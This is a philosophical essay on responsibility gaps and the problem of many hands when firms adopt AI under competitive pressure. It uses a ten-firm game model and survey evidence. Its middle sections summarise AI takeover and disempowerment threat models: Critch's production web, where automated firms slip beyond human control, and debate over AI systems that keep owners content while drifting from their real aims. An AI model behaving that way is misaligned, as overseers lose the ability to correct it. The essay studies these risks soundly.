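# The problem of many hands and responsibility gaps in competitive AI adoption

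## Responsibility, competition and an example with ten firms

Competitive adoption means handing tasks or decisions to AI mainly because rivals do so or look likely to. Firms do it to keep their customers, and states do it to keep up with other states. Each chooses deliberately, and often sensibly by its own standards, yet together their choices can produce an unchosen outcome, a result that none of them selected and almost none would have selected. Earlier writers have asked who is responsible for such results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible when many people contribute to a result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias later described a responsibility gap, which arises when a learning machine causes harm that its makers and users could not predict or control, so that it would be unfair to blame any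 of them.

Imagine an insurer in 2026 that has a person approve every claim before it pays. Two rivals drop that step and let AI agents, programs that act on their own decisions instead of only drafting text, settle claims in minutes. Customers start switching to the rivals. The insurer's managers do not think the agents are ready and would prefer that no insurer used them this way. But they lose business every month, and by autumn they drop human approval too. This is an example of delegation, which means letting an AI system make decisions that a person used to make or approve.

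The insurer is invented, but many real firms have done something similar. One survey covered 1,100 people in charge of IT or security, and 70% of them reported that AI now acts on its own in cases where, a year earlier, a person would have had to approve (Zorz, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026). Fewer organisations give AI authority over money and contracts. When the accounting firm EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% said they let agents start financial transactions and 19% said they let them sign and execute contracts (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026).

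Other surveys found much less delegation. TCS (2026), an Indian IT services company, found that only 10% of enterprises let agents carry out decisions without human approval across several functions or business areas. The figures probably differ because the surveys asked different questions. A firm that has only let an agent reset passwords unsupervised would count towards Zorz's 70% but not TCS's 10%. Plumb (2026) reported in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* that, among firms with autonomous agents, the share that let some changes to live software through on automated checks alone, or were building towards it, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, but it is evidence against a steady rise in delegation.

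A firm can also keep human sign-off but lose much of its benefit. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who reviews a shortlist drawn up by an AI system. The recruiter still has the authority to choose, but less control over how that choice was shaped.

These figures show how far firms delegate, but the evidence on why they do so is thinner and older. *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind* (Mousicos, 2025) reported on an IBM survey in which most executives were spending on AI to stay ahead, despite poor returns. However, 84% of the executives in the TCS survey ranked productivity as the leading source of value from AI, and productivity is a reason to adopt it with or without rivals. The two motives are hard to separate because a firm that cuts its own costs puts pressure on its competitors. It seems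 safe to say that some of today's adoption is competitive in the strict sense, but how much is uncertain.

### Five senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several meanings that people confuse. It overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), and it can refer either to who was at fault or to what someone ought to do now. An accident that doesn't involve computers is enough to show how these meanings differ.

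A bakery's van rolls down a hill at night, while the bakery's owner is asleep, and goes through a shop window. The driver had set the handbrake, but the cable slipped. A mechanic had serviced the brake that afternoon and skipped the final test because he wanted to get home.

Causal responsibility is contribution to the result. The mechanic has it, the driver has it because he or she chose the parking space, and even the slope has it, so something can cause a result without being at fault. The driver acted as a careful driver would, so only the mechanic is blameworthy, meaning that he deserves moral criticism for what he did or failed to do.

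The owner is answerable. She owes the shopkeeper an explanation of why she chose that garage and left the van on a hill, and she has to accept the shopkeeper's judgement of it, even if a good explanation clears her completely. Liability is the legal question of who has to pay for the window. Depending on the country and the contracts, that may be the garage, the bakery or an insurer, whether or not the payer was at fault. From the next morning, the owner also has a forward-looking responsibility to get the other vans checked. She would have had the same duty if someone had spotted the loose cable before the window was broken.

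So the claim that nobody is responsible for a harm can be true in one sense of "responsible" and false in another. If the brake had failed because of a flaw that no test could find, nobody would be blameworthy, but the shopkeeper would still have to replace the window and could still ask someone to account for the damage.

### Control and knowledge

Blame has stricter conditions than the other kinds of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal link to the outcome with some control over it, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The first and last both concern what the person could have done differently, so writers often combine them, leaving two conditions, control and knowledge. The mechanic meets both because he could have run the test and knew what an untested brake can do. The driver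 meets only the control condition, since she could have parked elsewhere but had no way of knowing about the cable.

Knowledge here includes what a person ought to have known, and that standard changes over time. The encyclopedia takes a case from a 1990 article by Friedman, about a programmer who released a worm, a piece of code that copies itself, onto the internet as an experiment. It spread far faster than the programmer had expected. Worms were new then, and Friedman asked whether the programmer had really been negligent. Nobody would now accept the excuse that the spread was unexpected. The standard is changing in the same way for firms that delegate to AI. In the EY survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that called for intervention, though EY did not assess how serious these were. "We could not have known" is already a weak excuse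 for an agent's ordinary failures, but it may be a better one for a harm that appears only after most of an industry has delegated to AI.

According to the encyclopedia's 2023 revision, most philosophers think that current computer systems cannot take the blame themselves. Sparrow and Asaro argue that nobody can punish a computer, because it cannot suffer. Véliz argues that a system that behaves like a moral agent but lacks sentience is only a "moral zombie". Hakli and Mäkelä argue that engineers gave the system its capacities, which undermines the kind of autonomy that blame requires. Stahl argued in 2006 that computers do not understand the meaning of the information they process. This is harder to claim of today's computers, so his argument has held up less well than the one about punishment.

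Dennett, by contrast, thought that a machine able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders proposed a halfway position in which an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, much as a dog can. People can modify or delete the program, just as they correct the dog. Johnson objects that this position draws attention away from the people who build and deploy the system.

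The dispute matters little for competitive adoption. The firms choose to delegate before any agent does anything, and the pressure to match a faster rival would be the same if the agents were fixed formulas in a spreadsheet. As for who is answerable for an agent's actions, Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that "the organization that switched it on owns what it does". That rule is workable when one firm's agent breaks one thing, but it is less helpful when ten firms each switch on an agent and the harm occurs only because all ten did.

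### Ten firms

Suppose ten equal firms share a market, and each either keeps human sign-off or delegates. If all ten keep sign-off, each scores 0. A firm that delegates takes 4 units of business from its nine rivals, 4/9 of a unit from each. If six or more firms delegate, they also cause a shared harm, such as a breakdown that spreads from firm to firm because too few people are checking anything. The harm lowers every firm's score by 3, including those that kept sign-off, and it hurts the public as well.

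If *k* of a firm's nine rivals delegate, the firm loses 4*k*/9 to them whatever it does. If it refuses to delegate, its score is −4*k*/9, less 3 when *k* is 6 or more. If it delegates, its score is 4 − 4*k*/9, less 3 when *k* is 5 or more, because the firm itself counts towards the six.

| Rivals that delegate | Score if the firm refuses | Score if it delegates | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
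| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 5 | −2.2 | −1.2 | 1 |
| 6 | −5.7 | −1.7 | 4 |
| 9 | −7 | −3 | 4 |

Delegating leaves a firm 4 better off than refusing, except when exactly five rivals delegate. In that case the firm's own delegation makes six and causes the harm, which takes 3 from the firm and leaves it only 1 better off. Delegating is therefore the better choice whatever a firm's rivals do, so all ten delegate. Each gains 4 from the others, loses 4 to them (4/9 to each of nine rivals) and loses 3 to the harm, ending at −3. If all ten had refused, each would have ended at 0. A firm that refused while the other nine delegated would lose the same 4 and 3 but gain nothing, ending at −7.

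Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners whom the police question in separate rooms. Each prisoner gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both get heavier sentences when both confess than when both stay silent. Delegating is the ten firms' equivalent of confessing. This can happen even if every manager is intelligent and well informed. Each can work out from the table that the firm will end up with −3, and that acting alone would only change its result to −7. Even if all ten firms agree in good faith to keep sign-off, each still stands to gain 4 by breaking the agreement.

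The same thing happens if the firms move one at a time, although the early stages look harmless. Once five firms have delegated, each of them stands at about 2.2, each of the other five stands at −2.2, and there is no shared harm. When a sixth firm delegates, it rises from −2.2 to −1.2, but the first five fall to −1.2 and the remaining four fall to −5.7. Those four now have more reason to delegate than the sixth firm had, because the harm is present whether or not they do.

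*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) distinguishes coordination problems, such as developing common AI platforms, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, where they diverge. If the ten firms only needed a common data format, they could mostly settle it by talking to one another. But they are in a race, so each would still do better by delegating, even after talking.

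The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that delegating moves business between firms but saves nothing. The TCS respondents, who cited productivity, would dispute this. Suppose delegating also saves each firm some amount *s*, so that each ends at *s* − 3 when all ten delegate. If *s* is below 3, the firms are still in a prisoner's dilemma, though a milder one. If *s* is above 3, they are glad that everyone delegated, and the harm to the public is something they impose on others, as a polluter does, rather than part of a trap they share. Which case applies is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between industries such as claims handling and weapons. The example sets *s* at zero to isolate the purest case, in which even the firms would prefer that none of them had delegated.

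It also makes the two conditions for blame hard to apply. All ten firms meet the knowledge condition, because they can read the table. The control condition is harder, because each firm controls its own choice, but once the other nine have delegated, the tenth can't prevent any of the harm by refusing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. All ten firms would have preferred 0, which they could have achieved as a group, but each got −3, even though no AI system seized power or disobeyed an instruction. Some researchers fear that the same thing could happen across whole societies, which they call gradual disempowerment. The example leaves open who is responsible for the harm, in which of the five senses, and whether anyone had control over it.

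## Outcomes that competition produces and nobody chose

An unchosen outcome results from many deliberate choices, and almost all of the people who made them would have rejected the outcome if someone had offered it to them whole. Such an outcome can be foreseen, although people often assume that a bad result of deliberate choices cannot be. Each of the ten firms can see from the table that it will end at −3 if everyone delegates, and each ends there anyway. By contrast, a council that widens a road and gets more traffic did not foresee the result, but it did choose the road. An unchosen outcome is also more than an unwanted one. When a firm launches a product that nobody buys, the failure is unwanted, but it follows from one firm's single decision.

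The essay *On the emergence of history's reins* lists three obstacles to choosing long-run outcomes: people understand too little, they care mostly about the near future, and they struggle to coordinate. The ten firms have only the coordination problem. The essay's example of a market outcome nobody chose is factory farming, which grew out of many separate decisions to eat meat and which many people find repugnant. This example is less clear than the ten firms, because many people who buy meat might still prefer cheap meat to a ban.

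A compromise can also leave everyone dissatisfied. Suppose some of the ten insurers want agents to settle claims of up to £500 without sign-off, others want a limit of £5,000, and they agree on £2,000. None gets the limit it wanted, but they all chose £2,000. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. It counts an outcome as chosen if, before the process starts, the outcome lies within the dominant actors' bargaining range, meaning the agreements they could all have accepted. A compromise like the insurers' can therefore count as chosen.

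The score of −3 lies outside that range. Before any firm delegated, all ten scored 0, and none would have signed an agreement that lowered its score to −3. If delegation saved each firm more than 3, all ten might well have signed, and the outcome would count as chosen by the firms, however much it hurt the public. Whether an outcome is unchosen therefore depends on whether we count only the firms' choices or also the public's.

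Assadi also excludes competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections or a market for customers. This exclusion could cover insurers, because governments generally want them to compete. A reasonable reading is that a government that sets up a market has chosen competition on price and service, but not every practice that competition later forces on the firms. The problem hardly arises for rivalry between states, since nobody set it up.

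### Farming as a test case

Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming got more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, and Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

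The example shows that competition can spread a way of life even when it makes the people who live that way worse off. It is a weaker test of the definition, because Assadi offers the competitive account only as a plausible reading of the evidence, and what Stone Age people would have chosen is a guess based largely on their health. They also couldn't have foreseen a world of farmers, so coordination was not their only problem. The ten firms are a better test because they know what is coming.

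Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a defensive advantage so strong that a community can ignore its rivals. For the ten firms, the equivalents would be a regulator, an enforceable agreement, and customers so loyal that no rival can take them. If competition always decides the future when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three will be missing. Someone who guesses that each has a 50% chance of being missing, given that the ones before it are missing, gets an estimate of at least one in eight, which is only as reliable as those guesses.

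Competitive pressure is not always strong enough to remove costly practices, and many survive in rich societies. Assadi also gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks these countries would be more competitive if they didn't.

### Orders that nobody designed

Many good outcomes also arise without anyone choosing them. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The economist Friedrich Hayek took up the idea in the twentieth century and called such arrangements spontaneous orders. Languages and market prices are examples. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers across the world use less of it without agreeing to do so or knowing why it is scarce. Hayek argued that no planner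 could gather the knowledge needed to do this equally well.

Spontaneous orders meet only half of the definition of an unchosen outcome. Nobody selected English grammar, but few English speakers would have rejected it. The ten firms, by contrast, would all go back to 0 if they could do it together. An outcome is therefore not objectionable just because nobody designed it.

But Hayek's argument makes the other half of the definition harder to apply. Whether almost nobody would have selected an outcome depends on how people would have judged it in advance, and they may have been in no position to judge. A claims manager who rejected automated settlement in 2020 might have changed his mind after seeing it work. The ten-firm example avoids this problem by fixing the scores, but real industries have no such scores.

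### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch discussed unchosen outcomes from an AI safety perspective in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one person.

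The ten firms behave the same way, and it makes no difference which of them delegates first. Persuading one firm not to delegate while the other nine do leaves that firm at −7 and prevents none of the harm, whereas a rule that binds all ten keeps them at 0.

Critch's main story is the "production web". Software companies sell a tool that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and it works so well that managers let it run their staff. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, faster than any human could follow, and stop using human-run banks, which are too slow. Governments lose the records they need for audits. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them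 down. The companies then use up farmland, water and finally oxygen.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce is the same. Critch accepts that listing what each agent did would also explain the disaster, and compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body. Explaining the disaster by each agent's actions suggests giving the agents better aims, while explaining it by the pressure to produce suggests reducing the competition between them.

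Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the story requires the AI systems to fail their own owners. He asked why a company whose AI serves its shareholders would pursue production for its own sake, and how the shareholders would lose the proceeds. An AI system that served its shareholders would also trade at full speed, but it would hand over the money when asked. Christiano added that the argument would apply equally to humans trading with one another. People who produce more gain influence, yet most of what they make still turns into things people want.

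Critch accepted the comparison with human trade. He thought people were on a slippery slope, though he didn't think they had mostly lost sight of their goals. Christiano also asked why an automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong. Critch answered that it would at first, but the board would then notice that these check-ins slowed the company and would tell the system to act without them. The system might warn that its decisions would follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead. Every board would wish the others would stop, but the boards would have failed to reach an agreement.

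Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of a misaligned one. He agreed that a system could serve its owner well and still be bad at bargaining. But he thought keeping human values would be too small a disadvantage for competition to remove them. He imagined an economy that saves 99% of its income and a person who saves only 95%, and estimated that this person's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case. Critch thought the early advantage of ignoring human values would be larger than this, and that it could build up in steps too small to alarm a regulator.

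In the discussion, Carl Shulman doubted that governments would let such a race go unchecked. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output. He added that these powers already regulate companies for much smaller reasons and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Critch still put the chance that such a race would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more.

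The ten-firm example depends only on the part of Critch's argument that concerns the boards. Even if every agent does exactly what its owner says and every owner knows what will happen, the firms still end at −3. Christiano's and Shulman's objections are much stronger against the ending of the production web scenario. Owners who could see the oxygen running out would have far better reasons to bargain than ten insurers who stand to lose 3 each, and AI systems that served them would warn them in time. An unchosen outcome is therefore most plausible when the harm is moderate, or when it falls mostly on people who have no part in the bargaining.

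### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended this kind of argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They make six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
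3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A company can turn economic power into favourable laws, for instance, and the laws into more economic power.
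6. If they all drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to the point where they cannot feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, so employers have needed workers, and workers have had money to spend. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

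Competition is the main force that starts the drift. The paper argues that as AI gets better at investment and supply decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that hand over control, and will eventually disappear if they keep resisting. The firm at −7 is in this position. The paper also lists incentives that depend less on rivals and would apply even to a monopoly. A company can copy an AI system far more cheaply than it can train a person, and it pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that the pressure may start earlier, when people working without AI have to compete with people who work with it and may have let it shape their values.

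In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the paper's scenario doesn't require AI systems to disobey, revolt or conspire. He thinks the paper is right and, if anything, too cautious. He reports that the economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. He thinks Cowen assumed that humans would own every AI system and therefore control it. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their systems act on their own, because they would otherwise lose to competitors who do.

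*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed criticism of the paper, also focuses on ownership. It argues that even if human labour becomes worthless, some humans will still own the companies and computers and receive the income from them. The likely result is therefore a few very powerful people rather than a world in which everyone has lost power. Only dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies. They would face the same choice repeatedly, so they could reward cooperation and punish betrayal, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They could also ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading. The post's guess is that disempowerment of all humans, with AI that does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

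This is a good objection to the sixth claim, but it weakens the idea of an unchosen outcome much less, because the post also accepts that markets and competition could disempower most people without any elite setting out to seize power. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone a loyal AI wouldn't be enough, since states and corporations pursue goals too. For most people, losing power to a few winners might feel much the same as losing it to nobody in particular. The difference matters a great deal for responsibility, though, because others could hold the winners to account.

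Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in such scenarios only ever makes things worse. The societies in them slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real ones have strikes, political movements and open conflict. He borrows from the historian Alex Roland the idea that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. That answer seems too quick, since wealthy industries have lost political fights before. But Roland's idea doesn't settle the matter either. The ten firms do make that decision, but they make it separately, so opposition helps when it leads to a decision that binds them all.

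A different doubt concerns speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI seriously as a transformative technology but hold that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capabilities. They criticise the belief that superintelligence will remove every such bottleneck, and they want reformed institutions and a more resilient society. If they are right, competition will push firms towards delegation more slowly than in the production web, and regulators will have longer to act, though the extra time will help the ten firms only if someone uses it to change the rules. Even a slow process can be one that nobody chose, as with farming, which took thousands of years to spread.

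### Forced by rivals or simply wanted?

All these arguments assume that firms adopt AI largely because of their rivals. The best recent evidence comes from a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Around 70% of the firms used AI in 2025, but only 7% described their use as significant, which fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues. Their main reason for adopting it was to improve business processes, ahead of cutting staff costs and supporting innovation. Firms therefore appear to have adopted AI mostly because they wanted it, rather than because of pressure from rivals.

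Tech.co, a technology site, reports in *Study* (2025) that 58% of the businesses using AI in its own survey said pressure from competitors was a motive. This evidence is weaker than the central bank's and gives a different impression, but the two results don't have to conflict, since a firm may want better processes because a rival already has them.

The central bank's researchers also ran an experiment that did not rely on the reasons firms give. About 80% of firms underestimated how many of their competitors used AI, by 18 percentage points on average. When the researchers told randomly chosen firms how many competitors had already invested, those firms raised their own planned investment by nearly 2 percentage points. Because the firms were chosen at random, the information must have caused the increase. This is better evidence than the pattern reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Intense AI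 Use Still Rare Among Euro Zone Firms, ECB Researchers Find*. The article reports that firms tend to invest when their competitors do, but they could all be investing because a better model had come out.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the firms felt forced. News that competitors have invested can be a threat, but it also suggests that the technology works. A study could separate the two by telling some firms about direct rivals and others about similar firms in a different market. If rivalry matters, the news about direct rivals should have the larger effect.

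In the ten-firm table, delegating gains a firm 4 whether none of its rivals delegate or all nine do. News about rivals would therefore change no firm's decision, and an experiment like the central bank's would find no effect, even though the firms are in the trap it was meant to detect. The lack of an effect would not show that firms are free of competitive pressure, although an effect would show that they respond to their rivals.

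A more informative question would be whether firms would support a rule that stopped every firm, including their own, from dropping human sign-off. In the example, firms that save less than 3 by delegating should say yes, and firms that save more should say no. Lobbying would be better evidence than survey answers, because a firm can tell a survey it supports a rule without doing anything to bring it about. A firm that drops sign-off while pressing the regulator to require it from everyone is probably adopting AI because of its rivals.

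## Thompson's problem of many hands

Thompson named the problem of many hands while writing about governments. Philosophers in the 1970s were debating "dirty hands", the question of whether people in public office may have to do things that would be wrong in private life. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of his original paper, Thompson (2004) complained that these philosophers kept imagining a leader who gathers the facts and carries out the decision alone. In real governments many officials each contribute a part, and he thought this made it "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

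Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that the two usual responses to the problem, blaming the person at the top and blaming the whole organisation, both distort the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical model blames whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the paper, he objected that authority is rarely as orderly as the model assumes. Superiors also have only imperfect control over their subordinates, so it is wrong to blame them for everything their subordinates do. Thompson also distrusted politicians' readiness to accept "full responsibility" for a subordinate's mistake. Accepting it does them little harm, since few people believe the leader was at fault, and it cuts short any inquiry into who was.

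The collective model blames either every member equally or only the organisation. This leaves no room for degrees of individual responsibility, so an official who argued against a bad policy is treated the same as one who pushed it through. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) added that blaming the organisation still raises the question of individuals, because its members bear the penalties and have to make the reforms. He doesn't object to fining organisations, as long as the search for responsible people continues.

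### Personal responsibility

Thompson himself holds that officials are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they meet two criteria. The causal criterion is that they helped cause the outcome, by acting or failing to act. The volitional criterion is that they did not do so in ignorance or under compulsion. Together these largely match the control and knowledge conditions in the bakery example. The causal criterion only determines whether someone is responsible at all, while the volitional criterion allows for degrees, so one official can be more responsible than another even if nobody can turn the difference into shares of compensation.

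Wikisum lists excuses for each criterion. Officials who deny causing the outcome may plead an alternative cause ("if I hadn't done it, someone else would have") or a null cause ("it's not my job"). The null cause also covers advisers who recommended a policy that somebody else adopted. Officials who admit their part may plead ignorance or say that pressure from others limited their choices. An insurer that justifies dropping human sign-off by saying its rivals will do so anyway is pleading an alternative cause, and it may also plead constraint.

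The official inquiry into the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 shows why Thompson wants investigators to look at individuals. The commission deliberately blamed a "failure of imagination" rather than any individual. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) thought this made the report much less useful. Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism adviser, had accused Condoleezza Rice, the National Security Adviser, of not taking the threat seriously. Clarke also had less regular access to the president than under the previous administration. So Rice may have neglected her duty, or the government may have designed Clarke's post badly. An investigator has to know who decided what, and what else they could have done, before recommending that the government replace an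 official or redesign a post.

### Hard to find, or not there at all?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the list for machine learning.

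Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels. In a software company, no one person makes all the development decisions, and separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program, often using other people's code. Programs also depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds more hands, because one team may choose the data, another may train the model, and a different company may adapt it for a use its makers did not plan. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through borrowed models as a solvable technical problem. On this view, someone is probably to blame but is hard to identify.

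The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors mean something stronger by the problem of many hands. Their 2012 paper on climate change, as quoted in an E-International Relations article, concludes that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change". Their later book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, defines the problem as a situation in which we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book distinguishes five kinds of responsibility and describes a version of the problem for each. Three look back (accountability, blameworthiness and liability) and two look forward (obligation and virtue). If the law made each of the ten insurers pay into a fund for the people harmed, they could have a problem of many hands about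 blame but not about liability.

Suppose an inquiry into a failed government programme finds three officials who knowingly cut corners. The inquiry has solved a problem of many hands under Thompson's definition, but the case was never one under van de Poel's, because some individuals were responsible all along. The difference matters when someone says that an industry has a problem of many hands. That claim is a reason to investigate further in Thompson's sense, but in van de Poel's it means that an investigation has found, or would find, no responsible individual.

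Thompson's later work brings the problem of many hands closer to a responsibility gap. He accepts that after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm from an oil spill or a banking crisis can still be far larger than all the individual faults put together. The resulting gap is partial, because people are still responsible for their own mistakes even though nobody is responsible for the full size of the disaster.

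Climate change is the usual example of the stronger kind. Piazza (2021), in *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change*, notes that economists have analysed it as a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse something they share, while ethicists have analysed it as a problem of many hands. Both can be right, because the economists are explaining why the harm happens and the ethicists are asking who is responsible for it. Both analyses also apply to the ten firms. But it is much easier to believe that nobody is responsible for climate change, to which billions of people each contribute a tiny amount, than to believe that nobody is responsible for a harm caused by ten identifiable companies with boards of directors.

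The article in E-International Relations rejects the conclusion about climate change partly because it leads to paralysis, but that doesn't show the conclusion is false. A better reply is that the conclusion doesn't have to lead to paralysis. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, drawing on work by van de Poel and Zwart, separates a backward-looking problem, where something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible, from a forward-looking one, where people need to act together to get something done. Even if nobody is to blame for past emissions, somebody may still have a duty to cut future ones.

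### Responsibility for design

Thompson's answer to his own shortfall is also forward-looking. Many disasters come from the way an organisation is set up, so he proposes holding people responsible for the set-up as well as the outcome. Looking for the original designers brings the problem back, because an organisation's structure usually results from many people's decisions over many years, and some of those people have left. He therefore wants governments and organisations to appoint particular people to watch for structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. If the same fault causes another disaster, it will be clear whom to blame, however many people were involved.

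These overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can put undue pressure on them, and knowledgeable, so that they can't plead ignorance. These requirements conflict, because the people who know an industry best have usually worked in it. Thompson's oil spill case shows a simpler design fault. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a single US agency was responsible for both encouraging offshore drilling and making it safe. Some of its officials were corrupt, but Thompson thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even if they had all been honest. The government later split the agency into three. A regulator told both to help its country's insurers adopt AI quickly and to make sure they kept enough human checks would have the same conflict.

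### What carries over to rivals

Thompson's officials work in one organisation. They share a stated purpose, a superior who can give them orders, and files that an investigator can read. The ten insurers share none of these, and they compete with each other for customers.

The hierarchical model doesn't apply across the ten firms, because nobody is in charge of all of them. A regulator can forbid them to do things but doesn't run them, and rival states have no regulator at all. The collective model needs a collective body to blame, and whether ten competitors form one is a separate question. Thompson's original problem still arises inside each firm. A board, a claims director and an IT department may all have had a part in dropping sign-off, and his method for sorting out their shares of responsibility works as well in an insurance company as in a ministry.

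A public inquiry can cover all ten firms, which no internal inquiry can do. In 2009 Congress set up a commission to investigate the financial crisis, and it looked at lenders, banks, rating agencies and regulators. By Thompson's account, it split along party lines over which cause was most important. The majority listed so many culprits that the minority objected, "When everything is important, nothing is." The members had the evidence but couldn't agree on how much each contribution mattered.

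An inquiry into the ten insurers would probably have the same trouble. It should be fairly easy to find out which of them dropped sign-off, since an insurer that settles claims in minutes is likely to advertise it. It is harder to judge how much one firm's choice matters when the nine others have made the same one.

The personal criteria still apply, because they concern what someone did, knew and could have done, none of which depends on having a common employer. The insurers' managers can all read the table, so the volitional criterion applies at least partly to them. Thompson also interprets the causal criterion so that a person can count as a cause even if the outcome would have happened anyway, though the scope of this interpretation needs more careful testing.

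One of Thompson's techniques works poorly for competitive AI adoption. When nobody seems responsible for a very large outcome, he recommends describing it more narrowly. It may be impossible to find one person who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to find who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well. This works because skipping the precautions is wrong whatever happens on other rigs. In the ten-firm example, dropping sign-off causes no shared harm as long as no more than five firms do it. The narrower description still identifies a manager who dropped sign-off, but that decision may not have been wrong on its own.

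Thompson follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that, when we single out one of many causes as important, we often rely on what we expected of the person. An oil executive who neglected a duty may deserve mention as one of the main causes of a disaster, even if the workers on the rig contributed more to it. An insurer has duties to its customers and shareholders, but no general duty to protect its competitors' business. To single out one of the ten insurers, we would also need a duty not to add to a risk that the whole industry is creating. That duty could come from law or from ordinary morality, but someone has to argue for it, whereas job descriptions in a government department already set out much of the relevant duty.

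### A remedy for competitive pressure

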